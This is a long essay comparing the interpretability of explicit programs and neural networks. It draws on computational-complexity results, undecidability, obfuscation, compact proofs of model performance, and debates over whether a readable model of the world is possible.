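Experiments on readers haven't settled whether code is easier to understand than networks, but theorists have also compared the two by how much computation it takes to answer a fixed question about a model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call one class of models more interpretable than another if answering the same question takes less computation in the worst case. They don't claim this is the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions depend on people.

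### Three questions about one loan

Suppose a lender approves a loan if at least two of three facts are true: the applicant has a job, has savings, and has a clean credit record. Ana has a job and savings but not a clean record, so the lender approves her loan. Barceló and colleagues study three questions about a decision like this:

- **Smallest change.** How few facts would have to be different for the lender to refuse? For Ana the answer is one, because without the job she would have only her savings. For someone with all three, it is two.
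- **Smallest sufficient reason.** What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the result, whatever the others are? For Ana it is the job and the savings together. Neither is enough alone.
- **Number of completions.** If only some of the facts are known, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? If the lender knows only that Ana has a job, there are four ways to fill in the other two facts, and three of them lead to approval.

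The lender could write this rule as a decision tree, as a linear classifier (count the true facts and approve if there are at least two) or as a neural network. With three facts the choice hardly matters, because a computer can try all eight kinds of applicant. With 100 facts there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ kinds, which is too many to try, and the form of the model determines whether there is a faster method.

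### Which forms allow a shortcut?

Theorists count a question as easy if the time to answer it grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete question, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds a solution quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Answering a #P-complete question means finding the number of solutions, which theorists believe is harder still.

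| Question | Decision trees and diagrams | Linear classifiers | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | easy | harder than NP-complete |
| Number of completions | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The diagrams in the table are decision trees whose branches may merge again, with the restriction that no path tests the same fact twice.

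A computer can find the smallest change to the facts that flips a decision tree's answer by working up from the leaves and recording at each node the fewest changes that lead to the opposite answer. For a linear classifier, it ranks the facts by how strongly each supports the decision, then changes the strongest first until the decision flips. The same ranking gives the smallest sufficient reason. Neither method works for a network with hidden layers, because the effect of one fact can depend on all the others.

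Questions about networks are never easier to answer than questions about trees or linear classifiers, but which of those two is easier depends on the question. Counting is easy in a tree because a leaf that is $d$ tests deep always covers $1/2^d$ of the possible inputs, so the computer only has to add up the "yes" leaves. In a linear classifier, it has to count the combinations of weights that reach the threshold, and there is no known shortcut for that. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard in a tree. The path to a leaf is always a sufficient reason, but some of its tests may be unnecessary, and a smaller reason may not follow the path at all.

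On counting, the gap between linear classifiers and networks is also wider than the table shows. The count is easy for a linear classifier with small whole-number weights, and a computer can efficiently approximate it for a linear classifier with any weights. Under standard assumptions, neither is true of networks. Barceló and colleagues also showed that, given a further unproved assumption, the smallest change is strictly harder to find in certain networks with 36 layers than in similar ones with 6.

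"Easy" here is relative to the size of the model, so a tree can lose its advantage by being very large. Suppose the lender has 101 facts and approves if most of them are true. A linear classifier needs 101 equal weights and a threshold. In a tree, every path must check at least 51 facts to settle the answer, so each leaf covers at most one in $2^{51}$ of the possible inputs, and the tree needs at least $2^{51}$ leaves, or more than two quadrillion. Even a method whose running time is proportional to the size of this tree is too slow to use. A diagram can compute the same rule with 2,601 questions, because paths with the same number of true and false facts can merge.

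### Restricted forms, not code in general

Networks do badly in this comparison because they can contain any logical formula. Barceló and colleagues show how to build one from logic gates. For inputs that are 0 or 1, $\text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ computes NOT, and $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + \dots + x_n - (n-1))$ computes AND, since it is 1 only if all $n$ inputs are 1. But a single line of ordinary code can contain any logical formula too:

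```
approve = (a or not b) and (b or c) and (not a or not c) and ...
```

Suppose this program refuses an applicant, and the applicant asks whether any change to the facts would lead to approval. To answer, a computer has to find out whether any input makes the formula true, which is the original NP-complete problem. The program is a single line with no loops, and every word has a plain meaning, but in the worst case this question is as hard to answer for the program as for a network.

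Trees avoid this difficulty because no path may test the same fact twice, so no path contradicts itself and each leaf has an input that reaches it. If a diagram may test the same fact twice on a path, it can contain "yes" leaves that no input reaches, and telling whether any input gets a "yes" becomes NP-complete. The theorems are therefore a reason to prefer trees and a few other restricted forms to a network, but not a reason to prefer a Python program.

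These results describe worst cases, and software often solves NP-complete problems involving large formulas from industry in reasonable time. A synthesized program or a trained network might also be much easier to analyze than the hardest one of its size.

### One decision or the whole model

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) extended the comparison from single decisions to whole models in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. For example, they asked which facts are enough to determine the result for *every* applicant.

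A single decision can have many equally good explanations. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has at least two of a job, savings and a clean record. An applicant with all three has three minimal reasons for approval, one for each pair. With $n$ facts, a decision can have roughly $2^n/\sqrt{n}$ minimal reasons. But Bassan and colleagues proved that only one minimal set of facts determines all of a model's decisions. In the loan example, that set contains all three facts, because each one can change the decision for some applicant.

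A computer can therefore start with all the facts, try leaving out each one in any order, and drop it if the remaining facts still determine every result. Each check is easy in a tree, so a question that is NP-complete for one decision is easy for the whole tree. In a network, each check requires running a verification tool, which may be slow, but there are only as many runs as facts.

For linear classifiers it is the other way round. One decision is easy to explain, because multiplying each input by its weight gives that input's exact contribution. But to find out whether an input ever matters, a computer has to check whether the other inputs can bring the total close enough to the threshold for this one to change the decision. In the worst case, that is as hard for a linear classifier as for a deep network. An auditor checking whether a model ever uses an applicant's age could therefore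 get an answer more easily from a large tree than from a long linear formula with awkward weights. Small whole-number weights, such as the points in Singh and Castillo's scoring systems, avoid the problem because few different totals are possible.

### Finding the part of a network that matters

Researchers who look for circuits inside networks face similar limits. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the problem of finding a circuit, below a given size, that produces the network's output by itself. The problem is NP-complete if the circuit has to work for one input, and harder if it has to work for every input. It remains hard for networks with few layers, and they ruled out several kinds of efficient approximation.

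A more modest task, finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit, is easy. Such a circuit gives the right output for an input and includes at least one unit known to be essential. A computer can find one by removing units one at a time until the output changes. The last unit removed is essential to the circuit that remained just before its removal, though other units in that circuit may do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automatic tool, which also removes one component at a time, succeeds mainly at finding circuits of this kind. That would explain why the circuits it finds often contain unnecessary parts and fail on untested inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents an automated search for circuits with provable guarantees.

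An explanation may match a network perfectly in more than one way. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes experiments on tiny networks trained to compute logic gates such as XOR ("one or the other but not both"). In these experiments, the same algorithm could fit several parts of one network equally well.

### Programs with loops

General-purpose code can also repeat a step until some condition is met, so no single method can answer certain questions for every program, however long the method runs. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every question about a program's behaviour, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

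The proof is short. Suppose someone had a tool that could always tell whether a program ever prints "approve". To find out whether some program P finishes, she could give the tool this program:

```
run P, hiding its output
print "approve"
```

It prints "approve" only if P finishes. The tool would therefore solve Turing's problem, so it can't exist. Similar arguments work for other kinds of behaviour.

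The counterpart of a circuit in a neural network is a program *slice*, the set of lines that can affect a chosen value. Programmers have tools that find useful slices, but Rice's theorem also implies that no tool can always find the smallest one.

A network of fixed size always finishes after a number of steps that can be calculated in advance. The digit network described earlier reads 784 pixels. If each pixel has 256 possible shades, there are about $10^{1888}$ possible images, and trying them all would settle any yes-or-no question about the network's outputs. No computer could do this in practice, but the method exists in principle, whereas no method can answer every such question about arbitrary programs. In this respect a network is easier to analyse than code, but only for a single run. The advantage disappears if a system can keep feeding the network's output back into it and storing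 results without limit.

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but in practice people can still prove things about a particular one. They can also choose a language in which every loop has a fixed limit, as coding rules for safety-critical software often require. The car controller, the three COMPAS rules and all RASP programs have no open-ended loops, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

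### Short programs that nobody could predict

With open-ended loops, even a very short program can be beyond prediction. This one is named after the mathematician Lothar Collatz, who studied such rules in the 1930s:

```
while n > 1:
    if n is even: n = n / 2
    else:         n = 3*n + 1
```

Starting from 6, the program goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 and stops at 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs to 9,232 on the way. Researchers have checked every starting number up to at least $2^{68}$ by computer, and the program always stopped. But after more than eighty years of work, mathematicians still don't know whether it stops for *every* starting number, even though a child can trace the program and nothing about its structure is hidden.

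The Collatz rule is famous because it is hard, so it may be unrepresentative. Research on busy beavers avoids this objection by considering all programs of a given size. The programs are Turing machines, minimal computers that read and write 0s and 1s on an endless tape. A machine with five states has a table of ten instructions. Each instruction either specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next, or halts the machine. There are about 17 trillion such tables. The fifth busy beaver number is the largest number of moves made by any of these machines that halts when started on a blank tape.

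In 1989 researchers found a machine that halts after 47,176,870 moves. Proving that this was the record required showing that every machine still running after that many moves would run forever. A group of volunteers, the Busy Beaver Challenge, reduced the problem to about 30 machines that its methods could not settle. *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) proves that one of the two hardest never halts. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (bbchallenge Collaboration, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) presents the complete proof, which the group finished in 2024 and checked with Coq, a program that verifies every step of a proof.

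Few five-state machines were hard to analyze, but it took 35 years to confirm the record for these ten-instruction programs, and one machine needed a paper of its own. Limiting programs to a few lines therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can predict what they will do. A theorem by Shane Legg also suggests that short programs can't do some prediction tasks well. Forbidding open-ended loops is more reliable, because it at least ensures that the program stops.

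### Every readable program has unreadable equivalents

Cryptography provides a second reason that an explicit program is not necessarily understood. Companies protect their software with simple obfuscators, the tools mentioned earlier that make code harder to read without changing what it does. Cryptographers have studied how thoroughly a program can be obfuscated.

The most ambitious goal of program obfuscation was to ensure that anything a reader could efficiently learn from the code, they could also efficiently learn by running it. Cryptographers proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. For some specially designed programs, every version of the code reveals something that nobody could efficiently discover by running it.

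A weaker goal does seem achievable. If two programs of the same size behave identically, an obfuscator can produce versions of them that no efficient method can tell apart. Cryptographers have shown how to do this for general programs, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. Suppose one program is clearly organised and the other is a tangle. After obfuscation, no efficient reader could tell which one the code came from, so no such reader could recover whatever made the first program clearer. Yet the result is still explicit code in which every operation has an exact definition.

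Nobody obfuscates a synthesized program on purpose, and existing methods of this strength are far too slow for everyday use, so an automatic search is very unlikely to produce a program this scrambled. But a search that scores only behaviour gives a clear program the same score as its unreadable equivalents, and there are many more unreadable ones. The practical danger is closer to the code in Bashir and colleagues' experiment, where a few dozen useless lines were enough to mislead GPT-4.

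### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Complexity results measure how hard it is for a computer to find an answer, not whether a person understands it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow makes this point in *Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023). If NP-complete problems turned out to be easy, a computer could find the smallest circuit for planning the shortest route through a set of cities, and nobody would know why it worked. Computer scientist Ryan Williams replied that the computer could then also find the shortest proof of any true claim about the circuit. People might not be able to follow the proof, but software could check it.

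Proving a statement doesn't always help people understand it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is correct but have learned very little from it. One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting.

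*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the length of a proof about a model can measure how well the model is understood. Someone who knows nothing about how a model works can still prove how accurate it is by running it on every possible input, but understanding the model should allow a shorter proof that skips most of that work.

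Gross and colleagues tested this on 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward layer. The input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the transformer has to output the largest. On average, the models were right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. By examining the weights, the researchers found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4, so a number 3 higher than another gets about 40 times as much.

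They then wrote 102 kinds of proof, which use this explanation to different degrees. Each one gives a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy:

| Proof | Computer operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Try only the simplest inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use most of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof relies on the fact that if one of these transformers is right on certain simpler inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the inputs that combine them. The third proof also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number, which lets the proof treat many small numbers alike by assuming the worst case for all of them.

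Shorter proofs used more of the explanation but gave weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues attribute this to places where the explanation doesn't quite match the network. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely. So the length of a proof reflects how much of the network the explanation covers, and the guarantee reflects how accurate the explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity.

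The main obstacle is the small errors that remain when someone replaces part of a network with a simple description. These errors largely cancel out in the real network, but a proof has to assume that they add up in the worst possible way unless someone can explain why they don't. In one case, the worst-case total was so much larger than the real error that the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that the cancelling often has no short explanation. They ran into this difficulty with a single layer and one simple task, and it would probably be much worse in a language model.

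### Could proof length rank programs and networks together?

A claim such as "this model is right on at least 95% of inputs" makes sense for a program as well as a network, so in principle the measure applies to both. The task of finding the largest of four numbers shows how the comparison could work:

```
m = a
if b > m: m = b
if c > m: m = c
if d > m: m = d
```

After each line, `m` is the largest number so far, so at the end it is the largest of all four. This proof takes four short steps, guarantees 100% accuracy, and works for any numbers. The best of the short proofs for the transformer needs millions of operations and guarantees much less. By this measure, people understand the program far better than the transformer, which is surely correct.

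The measure also gives sensible results in some harder cases. A literal translation of the transformer into Python would score about the same as the original, because every step of a proof about one carries over to the other. The Collatz program would score badly despite being short, because decades of work have produced no proof that it always stops.

This argument is less convincing for large trees. If the 10,000-node tree discussed earlier tests yes/no facts, a computer can prove exactly what share of possible applicants it approves by adding up about 5,000 leaves. This proof is much shorter than trying every applicant, but a clerk who read it would still not know which applicants the tree tends to approve. Proof length is a good guide to human understanding only if the proof is short enough for a person to read, which rules out even the third proof in the table.

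A ranking would also depend on how hard people had looked for proofs. No method can find the shortest proof in every case, so a long proof may mean that the model is obscure or that nobody has found a shorter one yet. Programmers have been proving things about code since the 1960s, which would give programs an advantage. And the measure needs an exact definition of a right answer. Such a definition is simple for finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for a good translation or a helpful reply, so the measure doesn't yet work for programs or networks that do tasks like these.

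## Does the difficulty come from the form or from the subject matter?

People would very much like a readable replacement for the networks that translate and hold conversations. Nobody has written or synthesized a program that does either task as well as a language model, so researchers can only argue about what such a program would be like. Some think networks are hard to understand because of their form, and expect a program with the same abilities to be clearer. Others attribute the difficulty to the subject matter, and think that anything containing as much knowledge about the world as a language model will be hard to read in any form.

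### Do the names do all the work?

Wentworth begins *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* with a diagram of the kind used by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It shows what makes a pavement slippery:

```
season -> sprinkler -> wet pavement -> slippery pavement
season -> rain      -> wet pavement
```

The labels make this diagram look much easier to understand than a neural network, but the calculations use only the arrows and their probabilities. Wentworth points out that the same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which both affect sleep, which affects the next day's work. To him, interpretability means connecting the parts of a model to things in the world, which is as hard for a diagram as for a network. A variable labelled "tree" needs checking just as much as a unit that seems to respond to trees. He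 even sees an advantage in networks, because nobody assumes they understand an unlabelled unit.

One reply is that the structure remains when the names are removed. Suppose the five parts are called only A to E, in the order season, sprinkler, rain, wet pavement, slippery pavement. Every route from A to E passes through D, so a reader who knows the value of D can learn nothing more about E from A, B or C. In the first version of the story, then, the season doesn't matter once someone has dried the pavement. In the second, the season affects work only through sleep. Someone who builds a system as a huge diagram like this knows from the start that it does standard probability calculations on the diagram. Researchers would consider it great progress to discover the same about a trained network, even without labels for the nodes.

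Many synthesized programs have this advantage because people designed the language they are written in. Some programs for analysing measurements over time combine a few standard components, such as a steady trend, a repeating cycle and a sudden change. A reader can see whether such a program includes a repeating pattern, whatever its variables are called. The extent of this advantage in a large model is an empirical question. A diagram with a billion arrows learned from data may have very few bottlenecks like D, in which case a reader would learn much less from its structure.

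Some program synthesis researchers also think that being able to trace a decision through a tree is an advantage over networks, and for a single decision it is. But a language model writes an answer one token at a time, reading its own earlier tokens as it goes. A tree that did the same would produce 500 traces for a 500-token answer. A reader could follow each of them and still not know how the tree had solved the problem, or whether it would solve the next one.

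### Where names come from

Variable names in ordinary code often match what the variables represent. A program may set `season` from a calendar and `sprinkler` from a sensor on a valve, and a reader can confirm this by tracing each variable to its source. Training does not require a neural network to represent the two separately. If the network can predict wet pavements better by ignoring the valve sensor when other inputs suggest a fault, training will encourage that, and there may no longer be a unit that corresponds to the sensor reading.

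Reading code can also show that a function's name is wrong. Suppose a function called `is_tree` only counts green pixels. A reader can predict, without testing it on pictures, that it will miss bare trees in winter. Wentworth would say that the function is not interpretable as a tree detector, because it doesn't reliably detect trees. But the reader could learn this from the code, and it would have been much harder to learn from a neural network's weights.

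Naming works less well for concepts that a search invents, since nobody chose them for a reason. Language models can suggest names, as they already do for code whose original names have been scrambled. But a suggested name is a hypothesis that someone has to test on new cases, just as they would for a unit in a neural network. Some useful concepts may also have no short name, such as the individual hunches that a leading mathematician uses to choose a promising approach.

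Wentworth's argument also applies to programs written by people. A variable can come to represent something other than what its name suggests, and many ordinary bugs are cases of this. So he is right that a name doesn't guarantee what a variable represents. But code may still be easier to interpret than a network, because it is often easier to check what a variable represents in code.

### Five parts or a trillion

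A reviewer of *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable* agreed with its main point but thought the title too strong, because it doesn't account for the number of unlabelled parts. If a program needs 5 such parts for some task and a network needs 5,000, the program is obviously easier to understand. If the program needs a trillion and the network needs a quadrillion, nobody can understand either, though the program may still be easier in some technical sense.

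At ten seconds per part, a reader needs 50 seconds for five parts and about 14 hours for 5,000. A trillion parts would take more than 300,000 years, so taking a thousand times longer to read a quadrillion hardly matters. The reviewer wishes Wentworth had distinguished today's probabilistic programs, which typically have a handful of parts that people can interpret, from programs scaled up to general intelligence, which the reviewer expects to have billions of unlabelled parts.

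Whether $M$ is much smaller than $N$ is an empirical question and probably depends on the task. Another commenter expected $M$ to be much smaller in only two situations. One is when people understand the process well enough to restrict the model heavily, as in a physics experiment. The other is when the data are so noisy that a simple model captures everything there is to learn. Rudin gives this second reason for the success of small models on criminal records and similar tabular data. Ordinary language fits neither case well, because people have no compact theory of it and there is still more for large models to learn from it.

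### Would any model of the world be vast?

*Glass box learners want to be black box* (Wyeth, 2025) discusses whether a clear, elegant program for intelligence would be safe. A commenter asked whether the source code of such a program would contain facts like "tires are usually black". If it would, the code would be enormous and hard to follow, because the world has a great many facts and most have exceptions, such as tires that are muddy or were never black. If it would not, the program must be a learning algorithm that discovers these facts. That algorithm could be short and readable, but the short, readable algorithm behind GPT-3 produced a network that nobody could read.

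This is a good argument against expecting readable source code to make a system understandable. A learner's code can be readable when what it learns is not, and a user who wants to know what a system has learned about tyres needs the learned content to be readable. Program synthesis is meant to make that content readable, because its result is a text even if the search that produces it is obscure. The commenter's first option then applies, and the text has to be long.

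It is unclear how long a text containing all this knowledge would be. An adult who knows 20,000 words might know ten simple facts about the meaning of each, or 200,000 facts. At ten seconds per fact, a person could read them all in about 14 weeks of full-time work. The real number could easily be hundreds of times higher, and the facts also have to work together, as Cyc's builders found. Even so, the amount of knowledge alone doesn't make a text unreadable. People can look things up in an encyclopedia even though it is far too long for most of them to read from beginning to end.

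Some people go further and predict that any kind of model would be about as hard to read as a transformer if it predicted text equally well. They reason that text can be about anything that exists, has existed or could exist, so a good predictor has to represent all of it. They may be right, but this is a forecast about models that don't exist. In the 2010s a synthesized program predicted text one character at a time about as well as the neural networks of its day, but none has come close to a current language model.

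### What the form adds

Other researchers accept that an equally capable program would be large but think networks add their own difficulties. One is superposition, and another is that a unit or direction can seem to have a clear meaning in one set of examples but mean something else in another.

The experiments with compiled networks support this reply, because they change the form but not the subject matter. A three-line RASP program became very hard to read once Lindner and colleagues compiled it into weights and compressed its variables. Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers also support it, since their circuits were much smaller than those of ordinary networks that predicted the same kind of code equally well.

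Form therefore makes a difference on small tasks. The experiments don't show how large the difference would be in a system that contains as much information as a language model. Removing superposition would help a lot if most of the difficulty at that scale comes from the tangled way networks store simple facts, but only a little if most of it comes from the number of facts and exceptions.

### A chatbot written by hand

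One thought experiment is meant to remove all the difficulties of form from a large system. In it, a huge team of excellent programmers writes a chatbot in Python. The chatbot has a chess engine for chess, an algebra package for equations, and a rhyme checker and syllable counter for poems. Its general knowledge is stored in a long list of facts, such as "penguins live in Antarctica".

Someone could then change "Antarctica" to "Canada", and the chatbot would behave consistently with the new fact. Penguins would appear in its poems about Canada and no longer in those about Antarctica. If a user asked what people in Canada traditionally ate, it might guess penguins but add that it knew of no record of this. The program would be far too long for one person to read, but someone could make this change correctly without having read most of it.

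Researchers can edit facts in networks too. In one experiment, they altered the weights of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But they had to find where the model stored the fact, and then test whether related answers had changed too. Whoever wrote the Python chatbot would know from its design where the fact was stored and which answers would change with it.

The thought experiment shows that a program can be long without being obscure, but it assumes most of what is in dispute. Modules for chess and algebra are easy to imagine because both have exact rules, but a module that tells a sarcastic compliment from a sincere one is much harder to imagine. The penguin edit also works only if every part of the chatbot looks up the fact in the same list. Good programmers would insist on this, but a search that scores only outputs might find a program that stores the fact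 in a hundred places.

*Constructability* proposes that AI systems write more capable AI systems in plain code, and argues that these might reach superhuman ability without the code growing out of control. One of its examples is a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements by a person watching its attempts. The researchers also spent two hours writing an explicit formula to score the attempts, but the resulting backflip was less elegant. At the time, code seemed unable to capture what makes a good backflip, but *Constructability* reports that AI systems have since written explicit code for features of this kind.

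This is encouraging for short pieces of code that people could not easily write themselves. But the code here only scores the robot's attempts, and in the original experiment a trained network still controlled the robot's movements. A scoring formula for one movement also needs very little knowledge, so the example is weak evidence about how long the code for a whole chatbot would be.

### Large models that teams understand

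Defenders of programs can point to large, useful models of the world that already exist as code. Unity, a game engine, simulates how objects move and collide. Pixar's RenderMan calculates how light forms an image. GLEAMviz simulates how a disease spreads around the world. Each may be too complex for any one person to understand completely, but its maintainers can explain what the parts do and change them. So not every useful model is too complicated to interpret.

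People wrote these simulators after scientists had worked out the relevant theory. A synthesized model of the world would lack both advantages. A few laws of optics cover every scene that RenderMan can draw, and the objects in a scene come from separate files made by artists. Nobody has a similar set of laws for what people write on the internet.

The simulators therefore support only the claim that a large explicit model can be readable if people already understand its subject. A search would have to discover the theory and the program together. FunSearch did something similar when one of its functions revealed a symmetry that mathematicians could use, but that function was very short.

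### Restricting how a program is built

Another argument for programs comes from security engineering, where a common rule is to restrict how people build a complicated product rather than try to secure it afterwards. Programmers can often prove useful things quite easily about code they write in a well-chosen formal language, but they may be unable to tell whether downloaded machine code of unknown origin contains a backdoor.

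On this view, a trained network resembles the downloaded program. Training may produce any calculation that lowers the error, including one as hard to analyse as the Collatz rule. The remedy is to use methods that can never produce such calculations. Mathematicians have proved partial results about the Collatz rule, but avoiding the loop would have been far easier than analysing it.

This argument distinguishes a program synthesized in a restricted language from one extracted from a trained network, even if the two look the same. Suppose a bank synthesizes a loan program in a language that has no way to refer to an applicant's age. The language guarantees that the program doesn't use age directly, even if it has a million lines and nobody reads them. If the bank instead extracts a program from a trained network and finds no mention of age, it still has to ask how faithfully the program represents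 the network.

The guarantee is also narrow. The language doesn't stop the program from estimating age from the length of an applicant's employment. A restriction ensures only what its designers thought of, and it doesn't give anyone the theory that Naur considered essential for changing a program.

Networks can have restrictions as well. The bank could leave age out of the network's inputs, and Singh and Castillo required their models, readable or not, to raise the predicted risk when an input got worse. Code allows finer control. For example, a language can permit a medical record to affect the decision only after a certain test has succeeded, whereas an ordinary network mixes its inputs in the first layer. Designers would have to divide a network into separate parts to impose the same rule. Some researchers recommend doing this, with a system's model of the world kept apart from the part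 that stores its goals. People would then know which part to examine, even though each might be unreadable.

The effect of restrictions on a system has to be measured, since mild ones may change very little while strong ones can cripple it. The sparse transformers needed far more computing power than ordinary networks, although their designers had not tried hard to make them efficient. A restriction hurts when it rules out patterns that the task has, but one that matches those patterns can help the search by removing bad candidates, especially in tasks that follow a procedure. Many programmers thought recognising a dog would be simple until they tried it, and nobody can yet say in advance which tasks have a compact solution in code.

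### Must a good predictor be complicated?

*Glass box learners want to be black box* argues that a short program for intelligence probably exists, but that it would grow as it learned and modified itself, until it looked like noise. Wyeth describes this as intuitive speculation with some mathematical support, including a theorem by Shane Legg.

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studied programs that predict the next digit of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. The complexity $K$ of a sequence or a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that there is a constant $c$ such that, for every $n$,

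$$\text{if } p \text{ learns every sequence with } K \le n, \text{ then } K(p) \ge n - c.$$

The proof constructs a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong, by making each digit the opposite of the predictor's guess. Take a predictor that guesses 0 at first and then always repeats the last digit. It guesses 0, so the sequence begins with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0, and so on, giving 101010... A predictor that repeats the digit two places back would get this sequence right from the third digit on, but it fails on 11001100...

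A program can print the sequence that defeats a predictor $p$ using only a copy of $p$ and a short loop that outputs the opposite of each guess. If the loop takes $c$ bits, the complexity of the sequence is at most $K(p) + c$. Every predictor with fewer than $n - c$ bits therefore fails on some sequence with complexity below $n$.

### What the theorem leaves open

A simple predictor can learn some complex sequences, although people sometimes summarise the theorem as saying that it can't. For example, a sequence of a million random digits followed by endless zeros has a complexity of about a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 learns it, since all its mistakes come in the first million steps. The theorem applies only to a predictor that can learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, including the one designed to defeat it. How complicated a program has to be to predict ordinary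 text is an empirical question, because ordinary text is not designed to defeat a particular predictor.

Under the theorem, everything inside the predictor also counts, including whatever it learned before the test. Wyeth's essay applies the theorem to language models on that basis. The algorithm that trains a transformer is fairly simple, but users interact with the trained model, which is very complicated and can pick up new patterns from a prompt.

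Code and weights are both programs, so Legg's bound is the same for both. It limits how short a predictor can be but doesn't determine how clear it is. A directory of a million unrelated telephone numbers can't be compressed much, but anybody can use it. Nobody can fully predict what the Collatz program will do, even though it is very short.

Legg derived a second limit, on what can be proved about predictors. For any consistent set of axioms that can express statements about predictors, there is a threshold such that, for every $n$ above it, no predictor can be proved to learn every sequence up to complexity $n$, even though such predictors exist. Suppose there were such a proof for some huge $n$. A short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then run the predictor concerned. The program would need only the axioms, the search procedure and the number $n$, and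 even a number as large as a billion takes just 30 bits to write down. The program would therefore learn every sequence up to complexity $n$ despite being very short, which the first theorem rules out.

This is a limit on proving that a predictor is extremely general. It doesn't stop anyone from proving that a particular controller never accelerates towards an obstacle, whether the controller is code or a network.

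Wyeth's essay offers another mathematical argument, based on Blum's speedup theorem. Some problems have no fastest program, because any program that solves them can be replaced by one that is much faster on all but a finite number of inputs. A commenter explained that in the standard proof, the faster programs replace long calculations with stored answers. Programs can therefore become faster and longer without containing any new idea. But the theorem guarantees these speedups only for specially constructed problems, so it is at most a hint about what happens when a program gets better at predicting text.

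### Could a compressed model of the world be readable?

Wyeth's last argument is that a perfectly compressed object looks like noise, because any visible pattern would allow further compression. Thane Ruthenis also starts from compression but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. *Research Agenda* (Ruthenis, 2025) is a plan for producing a human-readable model of the world in a symbolic language. Ruthenis expects that reading the model would be like learning a huge codebase and a new physics textbook at once, which is hard but within human ability.

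The plan depends on the claim that the world can be understood in simple steps. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, but they can understand bodies in terms of organs, organs in terms of tissues, and tissues in terms of cells. Someone who wants to know how a political crisis will affect a friend's job can think about the economy, then the friend's company, and ignore every other company. Ruthenis infers that this structure exists in the world and not only in human minds.

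Good compression should find any simple structure in the subject matter. Suppose a file lists the prices of 1,000 products with and without 20% tax. A compressor can store 1,000 prices and the tax rule, which is shorter than 2,000 prices and more informative to a reader. Ruthenis expects the shortest description of a large, varied collection of data to store shared information only once at every level, so that each general concept contains what its instances have in common.

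The description might still use an alien language. To prevent this, Ruthenis would measure the description's length in a language people know, such as Python. The description would then have to define any new concept in Python or in terms of earlier concepts, so a reader could work forward from the definitions. A neural network written out in Python would be very long because every weight counts towards its length, so the compressor should produce a structured description instead if one exists.

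The two views of compression are partly compatible. Removing repetition can reveal structure, as with the tax rule. But readers also rely on repetition, such as descriptive names, comments and intermediate steps, and a perfect compressor would delete all of these. It would also merge things that match by coincidence. If the tax rate and the staff discount were both 20%, it would use one variable for both, and an editor who changed the tax rate would also change the discount. Ruthenis expects problems of this kind and hopes to reduce them with practical adjustments.

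A more serious difficulty is that the shortest description may be useless to a reader. For the chess ending with a rook and a pawn, the shortest program that gives every correct answer is probably the rules of chess and an exhaustive search. It doesn't contain the ideas of a skewer or a delayed pawn, which made Shapiro's longer program understandable. A compressor would probably discover such ideas only if its program also had to answer quickly. The plan therefore needs a limit on running time as well as length, and it is unclear whether the program that best balances the two would be readable.

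### Which premises need evidence?

Ruthenis's main evidence that a readable model is possible is that people already have one in their heads. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people may be unable to break down some of their concepts completely. *Research Agenda* acknowledges this but considers human knowledge symbolic enough for the purpose. People can explain how a company is organised, but hardly anyone can explain how they recognise a face. Perhaps the knowledge people can put into words is also the knowledge that programs already handle well.

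Whether networks are avoidable is also an empirical question. If a language model has mostly learned a few million reusable concepts, a structured program could be much shorter than the weights. If it has largely learned small, unrelated tendencies, such as which adjectives sound natural with which nouns, even the shortest Python program would contain an enormous table of numbers. Ruthenis's measure of length would then favour something quite like a network.

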